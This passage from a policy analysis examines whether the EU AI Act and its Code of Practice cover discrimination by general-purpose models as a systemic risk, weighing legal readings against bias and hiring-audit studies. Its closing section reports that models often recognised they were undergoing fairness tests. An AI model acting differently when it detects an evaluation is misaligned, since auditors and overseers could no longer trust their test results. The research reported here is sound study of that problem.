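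### Doubt tests of the model for both kinds of harm

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on context even for weapons, hacking and disinformation, the risks that model providers usually test for.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary email about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. A company could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails, and it would then lose its marketing customers. They therefore prefer defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious sites.

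They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Much of the relevant information is already public, they write, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. An attacker who wanted help with those steps would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context separately. The essay dates from March 2024, before models could carry out long tasks on their own, and most of its examples involve models that supply text. But the argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse doesn't depend on the model being weak.

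Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for model tests. They want testers to find out what a model newly enables attackers to do, rather than whether it can be misused, since every model can be. The results would give early warning to those who build defences. They think outside organisations should lead this work because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot fix. They also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

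Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They write that their argument also applies to many other failures, including bias, "though less strongly", but they do not analyze this fully. The argument might be weaker for bias because a tester can see that something is wrong when a model gives different scores to two CVs that differ only in surname, even without knowing the employer. This is awkward for the Code. Its mandatory list consists largely of the kind of risk for which Narayanan and Kapoor consider model tests least conclusive, and it omits discrimination, where such tests may be somewhat more useful.

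In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models and datasets, judged discrimination and hacking to be better grounded than the other four risks then on the draft's list. But it doubted that either could be tied to measurable features of a model outside a particular use. It considered persuasion too dependent on context to evaluate at model level and called loss of control speculative.

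Its larger complaint was that the list left out careless but well-meaning use on a huge scale, which it expected to be the main source of harm. Its example was a model that summarises a person's whole history so that an office can decide on unemployment benefits. Hugging Face proposed to organise risks by how the harm arises, with one category for unsuitable use in critical settings. That category would include research on how biases add up when the same model influences several decisions about the same person or group. Model providers would promptly supply detailed information about their models, and independent researchers, perhaps coordinated by the AI Office's scientific panel, would do much of the assessment.

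Hugging Face's *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) did not ask for discrimination to return. It accepted hacking as a risk that companies can measure and mitigate, but suggested moving weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the optional list, at least until the next review. It argued that without a scientific consensus on how to assess these risks, a small developer could never prove it had done enough, while a large one could always produce some relevant test results. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in this argument, since many of the developers on its platform could not afford such testing. Its description of loss of control as close to science fiction is also harder to defend now.

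*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because the original essay allows exceptions. The practical question is which risks a provider can usefully assess on the model, and the answer may differ for surname bias, indirect discrimination and help with a cyber-attack.

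The more sceptical view is right only if context matters about as much for weapons and hacking as it does for hiring. If it matters mainly for hiring, the model providers' case is stronger. The sceptical view also depends on the alternatives existing, so someone must build the outside defences, fund the independent research and make providers share the necessary information, all quickly enough to keep up with the models.

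### Keep an open duty without a listed category

Few people have argued that the final Code's open duty to consider discrimination is ideal. The best case for it comes from the design of the safety chapter and the principles that Samwald and colleagues wrote into its recitals.

One of those principles is proportionality, which means that the depth of an assessment should match the risk. People use models with systemic risk in very different ways. A provider whose model mainly writes software may learn little from a study of bias in hiring, while one that markets its model to recruitment firms may learn a great deal. A mandatory category would require the full process from both. Under an open duty, the first provider could briefly explain why the risk is small, and the second would have to assess it in more depth. An open duty would also avoid the need to define capability tiers for a harm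 that may not depend on capability.

The open duty is also easier to keep up to date. Any change to a fixed list has to wait for a review of the Code, while providers can use the procedure for unlisted risks to respond to new evidence sooner. After release, a provider must check at least every twelve months whether its safety framework still suits the risks its models pose, considering how people use the models now and will probably use them over the next year. If thousands of employers adopted the same model in a short time, the provider would have to consider the effects at the next check, or earlier if it had good reason to think the framework was no longer adequate.

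The final text partly answers the objection about context. The recitals state that an assessment should include the software into which others will build the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. When a provider evaluates a systemic risk, the evaluation must match the conditions in which the provider expects people to use the model, based on planned products and known uses of similar models. So if the provider in the hiring example identified discrimination as a systemic risk, it would have to test the model in something like a CV-ranking tool, with similar instructions and documents, rather than only ask it general questions about ethnic groups. The recitals also encourage providers to cooperate with downstream companies and with representatives of the people a model may affect, who know things about its use that the provider does not.

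The drafters could also say that they never meant leaving a risk off the list to excuse providers from addressing it. In the third draft, they wrote that providers remain responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks even where the Code has no specific measure.

The critics' strongest complaint about the third draft still applies, however. Assessing discrimination is no longer optional in the sense that the joint civil-society letter described, but the provider makes the first decision about its own model and applies the condition about high-impact capabilities, which CDT saw as encouraging providers to ignore the problem. A company with a commercial reason to avoid further work could write a competent paragraph on why bias doesn't meet that condition. Defenders of the compromise must rely on the AI Office to read such paragraphs critically and ask for more.

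The compromise is right only if discrimination can in principle pass the test for a systemic risk. Otherwise, the duty to consider it is an empty formality. The compromise also depends on providers applying the procedure in good faith, and on the AI Office having the staff, information and will to challenge them when they don't. Finally, evidence of biased decisions has to reach the model provider from employers and applicants, because the provider otherwise has no reason to reconsider.

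### Where the positions part

Five questions separate these positions, and evidence or legal analysis can at least narrow each of them.

1. **Does the Act's definition of systemic risk cover discrimination?** The negotiators think that a model's wide reach can be enough. Model providers think the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and on a strict version of that reading even the open duty would have little effect.
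2. **Do more capable models discriminate more?** If bias grows with capability, or becomes harder to notice, the claim that it has nothing to do with the most advanced models loses much of its force. CDT believes there is evidence of this, while the companies' papers do not discuss any.
3. **Can tests of a model predict discrimination in use?** Those who want discrimination listed need tests that predict reasonably well. Model providers doubt that such tests exist for bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts about many other risks.
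4. **Does it matter that many organisations use the same model?** ALLAI and Hugging Face worry about errors that repeat or add up across many decisions. The companies behind the joint paper reply that a large number of users is not in itself a risk.
5. **Do other EU rules already deal with the problem?** The drafters relied partly on the Act's rules for systems and on other digital laws, but CDT argues that these leave gaps precisely where the bias comes from the model.

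## Whether the Act's definition of systemic risk covers discrimination

Under Article 3(65), discrimination by a general-purpose model is a systemic risk only if it can spread at scale along the value chain, has a significant impact on the EU market, and is specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination easily meets the condition about spread and probably meets the one about the market. Most of the legal argument is about the word "specific".

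### Spread and market impact

A bias against Turkish surnames in a language model could reach every CV-ranking tool built on it and every employer that buys one of those tools. One software firm might correct the bias in its own tool, but the other tools would still receive it from the model. The definition requires only that the risk "can be propagated", so a provider can't dismiss the risk just because nobody has yet found the same bias in several products.

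Market impact is harder to assess because it must be on the "Union market" but may result from harm to fundamental rights, most of which have little to do with markets. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe two readings. On the narrow reading, only economic effects count. That would suit the Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass laws to improve its internal market. On the broad reading, the EU market consists partly of legal rules and rights, so violating those rights on a large scale affects the market too. They prefer the broad reading but admit that the wording is not conclusive, because it still requires proof of an effect on the market as well as on rights.

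Discrimination in hiring would probably qualify on either reading. If employers across the EU reject good applicants because of their surnames, worse candidates get the jobs. If banks rely on biased credit scores, some people who would have repaid a loan can't get one. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, doubts that the word "market" makes much difference. The EU's law on online platforms has the same treaty basis and refers to risks "in the Union". Still, the impact must be significant. A single supermarket chain using a biased tool would hardly affect the EU market, so the provider would have to consider how many employers rely on its model.

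Biased hiring by a private company should count as a negative effect on fundamental rights, though a provider might also object that these rights bind governments, not private companies. Lawyers debate how far the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies between private parties, as *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains, but the Court of Justice has accepted that it can apply where EU legislation gives effect to a general principle such as non-discrimination. The equality directives do this for employment.

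### Three meanings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to understand the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The strictest reading of the definition, that the type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models, excludes too much. It would rule out discrimination, because much simpler software can also rank CVs unfairly, and the bluntest version of the model providers' case for removing discrimination from the list relies on this reading. But older models can also give some help to hackers and to people who want to make biological weapons, so the same reading would remove at least two of the four entries on the Code's mandatory list.

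A more moderate reading compares levels of risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. On this reading, a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models if it is markedly higher for them than for other models, even if the type of risk is the same. For example, an older model might give an attacker a little help with a pathogen, and a newer one a great deal.

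In the hiring example, suppose an older model wrongly marks down 3 in every 100 applicants with Turkish surnames. Discrimination probably qualifies as a systemic risk if the newest model marks down 9, but it does not qualify if the newest model also marks down 3, however many people suffer from it. Hacker and colleagues accept that, on this reading, a risk that is roughly equal across models is not systemic, even if it is high in all of them.

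The broadest reading requires only that the risk come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, whether or not other models have them. Reading a CV and writing an assessment of it is one such capability. A bias in the hiring tool could therefore count even if a model from five years ago would have been just as biased.

Hacker and colleagues would like the generous reading to be correct but conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the ordinary ability to produce text were enough. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, which suggests that capabilities are a matter of degree. They also argue that the Code views capabilities narrowly, because it lists entries such as hacking and weapons. This argument is weak, because the list that Samwald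 and colleagues drew up also includes using tools and processing images and audio, which many ordinary models can do. The argument from Article 51 is much harder to answer.

Comparing the most advanced models' level of bias with that of ordinary models can give different results over time, because the most advanced models keep changing. Suppose this year's most advanced models are three times as biased as ordinary ones, and their providers therefore treat discrimination as systemic. If ordinary models are as biased as those models were a year later, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, although applicants are no better off. Hacker and colleagues similarly object that a model can lose its classification as one with systemic risk when better models appear, even though people use it exactly as before. The same problem affects other risks, since help with weapons would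 also stop being specific to the most advanced models if cheap ones could provide it equally well.

### Whether wider use makes the risk specific

Although Hacker and colleagues adopt the comparison of levels, they conclude that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence, which they describe as mixed. Some studies suggest that larger models show less explicit bias, while others find that implicit bias grows with size. If advanced models are not clearly more biased, the risk must be higher for another reason. They suggest that people use advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more harm.

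For example, suppose employers use the older model to assess 10,000 applicants with Turkish surnames a year, and it wrongly marks down 3 in 100, or 300 people. A newer model wrongly marks down only 1 in 100, but employers use it to assess 100,000 such applicants a year, so it harms 1,000. The newer model is fairer to each applicant but does more harm in total. Counting the total seems reasonable because the Act's concept of risk includes severity, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

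However, a model's reach is not one of its capabilities. Article 3(65) already mentions reach separately, as one reason why a risk may have a significant impact on the market. If reach could also make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, the specificity requirement would add very little, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law with no function. The most advanced model is also not always the most widely used. A provider may sell its best model to a few customers at a high price and an older, cheaper one to thousands of software firms, which would give the older model greater reach.

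Hacker and colleagues also don't apply the argument consistently. In the same paper, they discuss hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These become rarer as models improve, and they see at best "a narrow road" to treating them as a systemic risk, for instance if advanced models' errors are more convincing. They don't rely on wider use there, but if wider use is enough for discrimination, it should be enough for hallucinations too.

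The argument is stronger where a new capability leads to the wider use. A CV-ranking tool that would work nearly as well on a small, old model is a poor example. But if only the most advanced models could run a whole recruitment process, from finding candidates to interviewing and rejecting them, without anyone checking, employers might hand over many decisions that people used to make. A bias in the model would then affect more applicants because of what the model can newly do. In that case, discrimination could be specific to high-impact capabilities even if the rate of bias had not changed. Hacker and colleagues assert a connection between capability and use in general terms, but they would need to show it for particular uses. Their argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that discrimination by an advanced model is a systemic risk in some cases.

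### Which models, or which risks

The politicians who negotiated the Act would avoid this comparison, because in their view capability helps decide which models are covered, not which risks their providers must assess. The harm from a biased hiring tool would count if the model behind it is covered and the definition mentions that kind of harm, whether or not the model's capabilities make the harm worse. In their letter to Henna Virkkunen, the negotiators also compared the Act with the EU's platform law, arguing that once a model is covered, its risks need no further test of severity or significance.

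This reading fits the text poorly. The negotiators quoted the definition's list of harms but not its opening words about high-impact capabilities. Those words describe the risk, not the model, so they limit the "systemic risks" that Article 55 requires providers to assess, because Article 3(65) defines that term. The negotiators' protest is also weak evidence of what the legislature meant, because they wrote it after the Act became law and spoke only for themselves.

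They do have a good argument from the structure of the Act. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, and the criteria in Annex XIII include its reach among customers, as Palumbo notes. Suppose the Commission designated a fairly ordinary model because half of Europe's recruiters used it. If only risks from the most advanced capabilities counted, the provider might have no systemic risks to assess, and the designation would achieve almost nothing. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have given the Commission this power for no purpose. A court could use this argument to justify a looser reading of "specific", at least for models the Commission designates because of their impact.

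CDT also cites other parts of the Act to support the negotiators. Under Recital 111, thresholds for classifying models should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and of "associated systemic risk". CDT sees no reason for a model that has crossed such a threshold to face a second test before its provider looks at fundamental rights. Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules if official standards neglect fundamental rights, and CDT finds it perplexing that the same neglect could be acceptable in the Code. These passages show that the lawmakers cared about fundamental rights. But a threshold can predict that a model poses some systemic risks without predicting which ones, and Article 41 concerns the quality of standards, not the meaning of Article 3(65).

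Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk by the harm alone and stating separately which models are subject to Article 55. That second rule could use training compute, benchmark scores, a release date or company size. It would be a practical way to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement, and it would not imply that other models are harmless. The proposal is sensible and would make the law roughly match how the negotiators already read it. But it would require changing the Act, whose current text seems less clear than the negotiators suggest.

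### The recital and the Commission's guidelines

Recital 110 of the Act is the best evidence that the lawmakers thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, though it is less direct than it first appears. Its opening sentence gives the dissemination of discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk, but a low score on a CV is not content that anyone disseminates. The recital later lists the ways models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination", which fits the hiring tool, among the risks to which international approaches had drawn attention. Appearing on that list does not quite make a risk systemic, but hacking and weapons are on it too, and the Code treats both as systemic.

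Recitals can't override articles, but Article 3(65) is unclear enough for Recital 110 to matter. The recital counts heavily against reading the definition to require a type of risk that exists only in advanced models, because it would then list a concern that could never qualify. It is less useful for choosing between the other two readings. Its description of risk as increasing with capabilities fits a reading that compares levels of risk, but its words about reach also fit one that looks at total harm.

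The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lean towards a stricter view. They describe systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". They also allow a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities, for example by citing benchmark results. Hacker and colleagues rely on this passage to reject the generous reading. The passage suggests that high-impact capabilities are more than the ordinary ability to write text, but it concerns how models are classified and does not explain how to decide how much higher a risk must be in an advanced model before it counts as systemic.

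The guidelines' short description of systemic risk also leaves out the word "capabilities". This omission is weak support for arguing that a risk can be specific to the most advanced models because of how people use them, since the description is only a summary and the European Commission quotes the full definition a few pages later. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so they matter a good deal until a court rules.

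### What "systemic" means for platforms and banks

EU law already treats discrimination as a systemic risk in another setting. The Digital Services Act's *Article 34* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including negative effects on non-discrimination. The duty applies to designated services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision* (2025). It doesn't matter how advanced their technology is. A job site of that size would have to consider whether it ranked applicants unfairly, even if smaller sites were just as unfair.

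Palumbo argues that "systemic risk" means much the same in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act: large-scale harm to people and society. As evidence, he notes that if a very large platform builds a model into its service and meets its duties under the Digital Services Act, the AI Act's recitals presume that it has met the corresponding duties for the model, unless significant new risks emerge. This presumption would be strange if the two laws dealt with unrelated kinds of harm. But the comparison also supports the opposing view. The EU had named non-discrimination in the Digital Services Act in 2022, so lawmakers could have done the same in the AI Act. Instead, they wrote a definition with a condition about capabilities that the Digital Services Act does not contain.

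A recent judgment removes one possible objection to counting discrimination as a systemic risk. Amazon had asked the EU's lower court, the General Court (2025), to annul the Commission's April 2023 decision to designate its store as a very large platform. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, recounts Amazon's argument that online marketplaces cannot pose systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not depend on each other. The court disagreed, holding that the platform law concerns risks to society as a whole that may affect a significant portion of the EU's population, and that independent marketplaces can pose such risks. By the same reasoning, a biased model could pose a systemic risk through many separate decisions, without any chain reaction between them. But the court was interpreting a different law and had no reason to consider what makes a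 risk specific to certain capabilities.

Amazon's comparison with banks was natural, because the term "systemic risk" became established in finance. The European Union's regulation on the board that monitors such risks defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy and the internal market. The classic case is a banking panic, in which one bank's failure brings down others. Discrimination in hiring doesn't normally spread this way, since one supermarket's rejection of an applicant does not cause another's, although a shared model may lead both to reject the same person. Yet the financial definition is broader than the AI Act's in one respect, because it recognizes that every type of financial institution, not only the most sophisticated, may be systemically important to some degree.

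Hacker and colleagues draw on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to propose four criteria for a systemic risk:

- the harm is large in scale and scope;
- it is collective, amounting to more than the sum of the harms to individuals;
- it may be irreversible;
- complex connections allow it to spread in ways that are hard to predict.

They think large-scale discrimination meets all four criteria. A biased model clearly meets the scale criterion if it affects a substantial part of a protected group across the EU. The case for collective harm is also good, because a group that repeatedly loses jobs, loans and homes may lose political influence too. Irreversibility is more debatable, because a provider can correct a model but an applicant who spent three years out of work can't get those years back. The argument about connections is the weakest, because it depends on an undemonstrated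 claim that stereotypes in one area of life reinforce disadvantage in others. The criteria exclude how advanced a model is by design, so a risk could meet all four and still not meet the definition in Article 3(65).

### Who could settle the question

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could act first by publishing guidance on the word "specific" or asking a provider to explain why it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. A court could still reject the Commission's interpretation. The Commission can also adjust the thresholds for classifying models, but that would change which providers have duties, not what counts as a systemic risk.

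A case usually reaches the EU courts only when someone challenges a decision. If the Commission fined a provider for failing to assess discrimination, the provider could ask the General Court to annul the fine, as Amazon did with its designation, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This would be slow, given that more than two and a half years passed between Amazon's designation and the judgment. A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice, for example during a dispute between a model provider and the software firm behind a hiring tool. Civil-society groups have fewer options, because they may have no decision to challenge if the Commission accepts a provider's view that discrimination is not systemic.

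If the courts found that the Act covers discrimination, a provider probably could not avoid assessing it by arguing that the assessment was too expensive. Stanescu notes that the court in Amazon's case accepted that the platform duties could be costly and technically complex, but upheld them because the legislature has broad discretion in such matters and only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure would be unlawful.

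Parliament and the member states, which have already amended other parts of the Act, could settle the question by rewriting the definition in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues recommend removing both the restriction to the most advanced models and the reference to the Union market. Until then, they want guidelines or a new recital to clarify that an impact on the market includes an impact on fundamental rights. But reopening the definition would be risky for anyone who wants discrimination covered, because a majority could narrow it instead.

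## Whether more capable models discriminate more

If the AI Act covers only risks that are markedly higher in the most advanced models, it matters whether those models discriminate more than others. People who argue about this often combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that a more capable model treats groups more unequally in each decision. The second is that its bias is harder to detect, whether or not it is larger. The third is that people may let more capable models make more decisions, so that even a small bias harms more applicants.

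Researchers mean different things by "more capable". Some compare large and small versions of the same model, some compare new models with old ones, and a few use scores on tests of general ability. These comparisons can give opposite results.

### Early studies of model size

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which was uncomfortable using the phone. The description doesn't say, so the right answer is "can't be determined". A model that chooses the grandfather is relying on a stereotype about age.

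Without instructions to avoid bias, larger models gave more biased answers. Asking for an unbiased answer and having the model first write out how to avoid stereotypes reversed this trend and cut the largest model's bias score by 84 percent. These instructions began to work at about 22 billion parameters, so larger models were also easier to correct.

The correction could go too far. In a test about admission to a law school course, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and the written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. The result also depended on how much the model had been trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. With less of this training, a model given the same instruction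 treated the two students equally.

Later research has questioned how well models understand such instructions. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues found that repeating the instruction over several rounds at least leads to a stable result.

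A more worrying pattern appeared when nobody mentioned race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the person who wrote each tweet. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7 percent of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1 percent. They sentenced defendants guilty of murder to death in 27.7 and 22.8 percent of cases, respectively.

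Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of this covert prejudice, even though they described African Americans more favourably when asked directly. Training with human feedback seemed to improve only the stereotypes that models expressed openly, as the covert ones did not change significantly. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that this training widens the gap between the two.

These results are now a weak guide to the most advanced models. Ten of the 12 models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 with at most about 3 billion parameters, and the finding about human feedback came from comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5.

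### Biased associations and biased decisions

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly declined to guess on 98 percent of the BBQ questions that lacked enough information. They then tried a less direct test, based on one psychologists use on people, and published the results in the journal PNAS as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025).

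In this test, a model receives a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings and family, plus the share of Ben's words that concern work, minus 1. It is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time and 0 if it shows no pattern. Bai and colleagues ran versions of the test for 21 stereotypes on eight models and found bias in 19 of the stereotypes. In one response, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

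Bai and colleagues found that larger models generally had stronger biased associations. They also asked the models to make related decisions, such as which of two applicants should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white applicant for the executive job. Across all the models, decisions were biased against disadvantaged groups, but less strongly than associations, and this bias did not increase with model size. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that larger models discriminate more is therefore relying on its results for word associations, not decisions.

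Larger models do seem to show more bias when they compare groups directly. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports 15 correlations between models' number of parameters and their bias, covering gender, race and religion on five benchmarks. Nine of the correlations were significant, all positive, when the models had to compare groups, but only one was significant when they considered each group separately.

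But newer models of a similar size can be much less biased. The same study includes four models from the Chinese Qwen family, each with 27 to 35 billion parameters. When told to answer at random, the oldest scored 45.2 for bias on one benchmark, and the next three scored 19.0, 11.7 and 3.0. The developers had evidently changed something other than size.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, may explain such improvements. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes with reasoning on and off. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, and the average score was 0.413 for GPT-4.1, without reasoning, and 0.130 for o3, with reasoning. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash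 and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

Reasoning is one of the main ways models have become more capable, so these results are evidence against the idea that biased associations must grow with capability. They also suggest that the developer's choices matter, because reasoning reduced biased associations in some companies' models but not in others'. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for associations unrelated to social groups, so reasoning does not weaken every association a model has learned.

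### Hiring audits of newer models

The hiring studies are closer to the CV-ranking example. Researchers give a model two applications that differ only in a signal of race or gender, usually a name, and check whether it treats them differently.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias with short prompts that warned against discrimination. Karvonen and Marks then kept the warning and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With a description from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing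 Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

Small changes to the task had large and unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but it returned when the employer wanted only the top 10 percent of applicants. There was no sign that the most advanced models were the worst. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, had an 11-point gap with the same description of Meta.

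Karvonen and Marks corrected the problem by altering the models directly. They identified the patterns of internal activity that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral value while the model ran. This usually reduced the gap to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so they could use it only on open models. A software firm that rents a closed model from its provider can't use it.

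Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American job adverts and invented four pairs of applicants for each, identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. Each model judged 24,024 such pairs and answered only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers also tested 13 of the models for gender bias. Some of the gaps, in percentage points, were:

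| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

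The change in direction between 2023 and later years therefore depends on a single old model. The panel also includes mostly small, cheap versions of the leading American companies' models, so it provides less evidence about the most advanced ones. Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama, and the smaller had the larger bias. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion showed no clear gap.

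A bias in favour of Black or female applicants can still be unlawful in the EU, because the definition of direct discrimination also protects men and white people. EU law does allow some measures to help disadvantaged groups. A supermarket whose hiring tool rejected men because of their sex would have a legal problem even if the tool's developer had meant to prevent bias against women. But CDT and other critics of the Code worry mainly about harm to minorities, and recent American hiring audits support that worry less than the older studies do. These audits used names and colleges familiar in the United States, so they offer little evidence of how a model would treat an applicant with a Turkish surname in Germany.

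The most recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less evidence of discrimination. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people together. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender showed a difference that remained significant after statistical correction. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white applicants was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Applicants at the top of a list tended to rank slightly higher, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference.

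Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by planting artificial disparities in the medical rankings. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so the models may still have weak biases, especially in lending and medicine. Their prompts were also very short. Karvonen and Marks had found bias only after adding realistic details, so finding none with short prompts does not establish how these newer models would behave inside an actual hiring tool.

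### Bias and general ability

Few studies compare bias with a measure of general capability. *PowerBench* (2026) does so for requests that would shift power from some people to others, checking whether models refuse some requesters more often. Across more than 20 models, bias by nationality or language showed no detectable relationship with capability. The only bias that grew with capability was against requesters who were AI agents, whom equality law does not protect. The sample is too small to rule out a weak relationship between capability and bias against people.

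Results for other tasks are just as mixed. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images and text. Within the same model families, racial bias rose steeply with size when the models wrote stories but fell with size when they answered exam-style questions. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had five OpenAI models invent characters and measured how strongly traits such as ethnicity and gender predicted the characters' social class, education, jobs and interests. The links did not weaken steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and often became stronger again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

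Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested three families of smaller models in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* and also found that bias did not consistently rise or fall with size. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on BBQ did rise, however, from 39 percent with 1 billion parameters to 92 percent with 12 billion.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that more capable models discriminate more in each decision, nor does it show that progress will remove bias. A provider could still find a task in which its newest model is much more biased than ordinary ones, and discrimination in that task might then meet a strict reading of the Act. But the provider would have to compare its model with ordinary models available at the same time. Most of these studies instead compare model sizes or generations. Today's best models could be more or less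 biased than today's ordinary ones even if bias has fallen since 2023.

### Bias that is harder to detect

There is better evidence that simple tests now miss biases that other tests reveal. GPT-4 scored well on BBQ but still made biased associations, and *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast for models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, several biased models would have looked fair if tested only with short prompts.

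A model's own explanations are not much help in detecting discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the applicant's apparent race or gender. The written explanations contained plausible comments about skills and experience but no mention of either trait.

A low bias score on BBQ can also mean that a model avoids questions, which makes it less useful rather than fairer. Paxton and colleagues compared compressed versions of each model, which use less memory, with the originals. In 26 cases the compressed version gave fewer biased answers, but in 20 of those it also chose "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer.

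Recent models may recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, it identified a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time without being offered that answer. The models had ranked all such applications equally, but they did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings may not have been deliberate good behaviour. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, the models almost never volunteered that it was about bias, and still showed no clear demographic preference.

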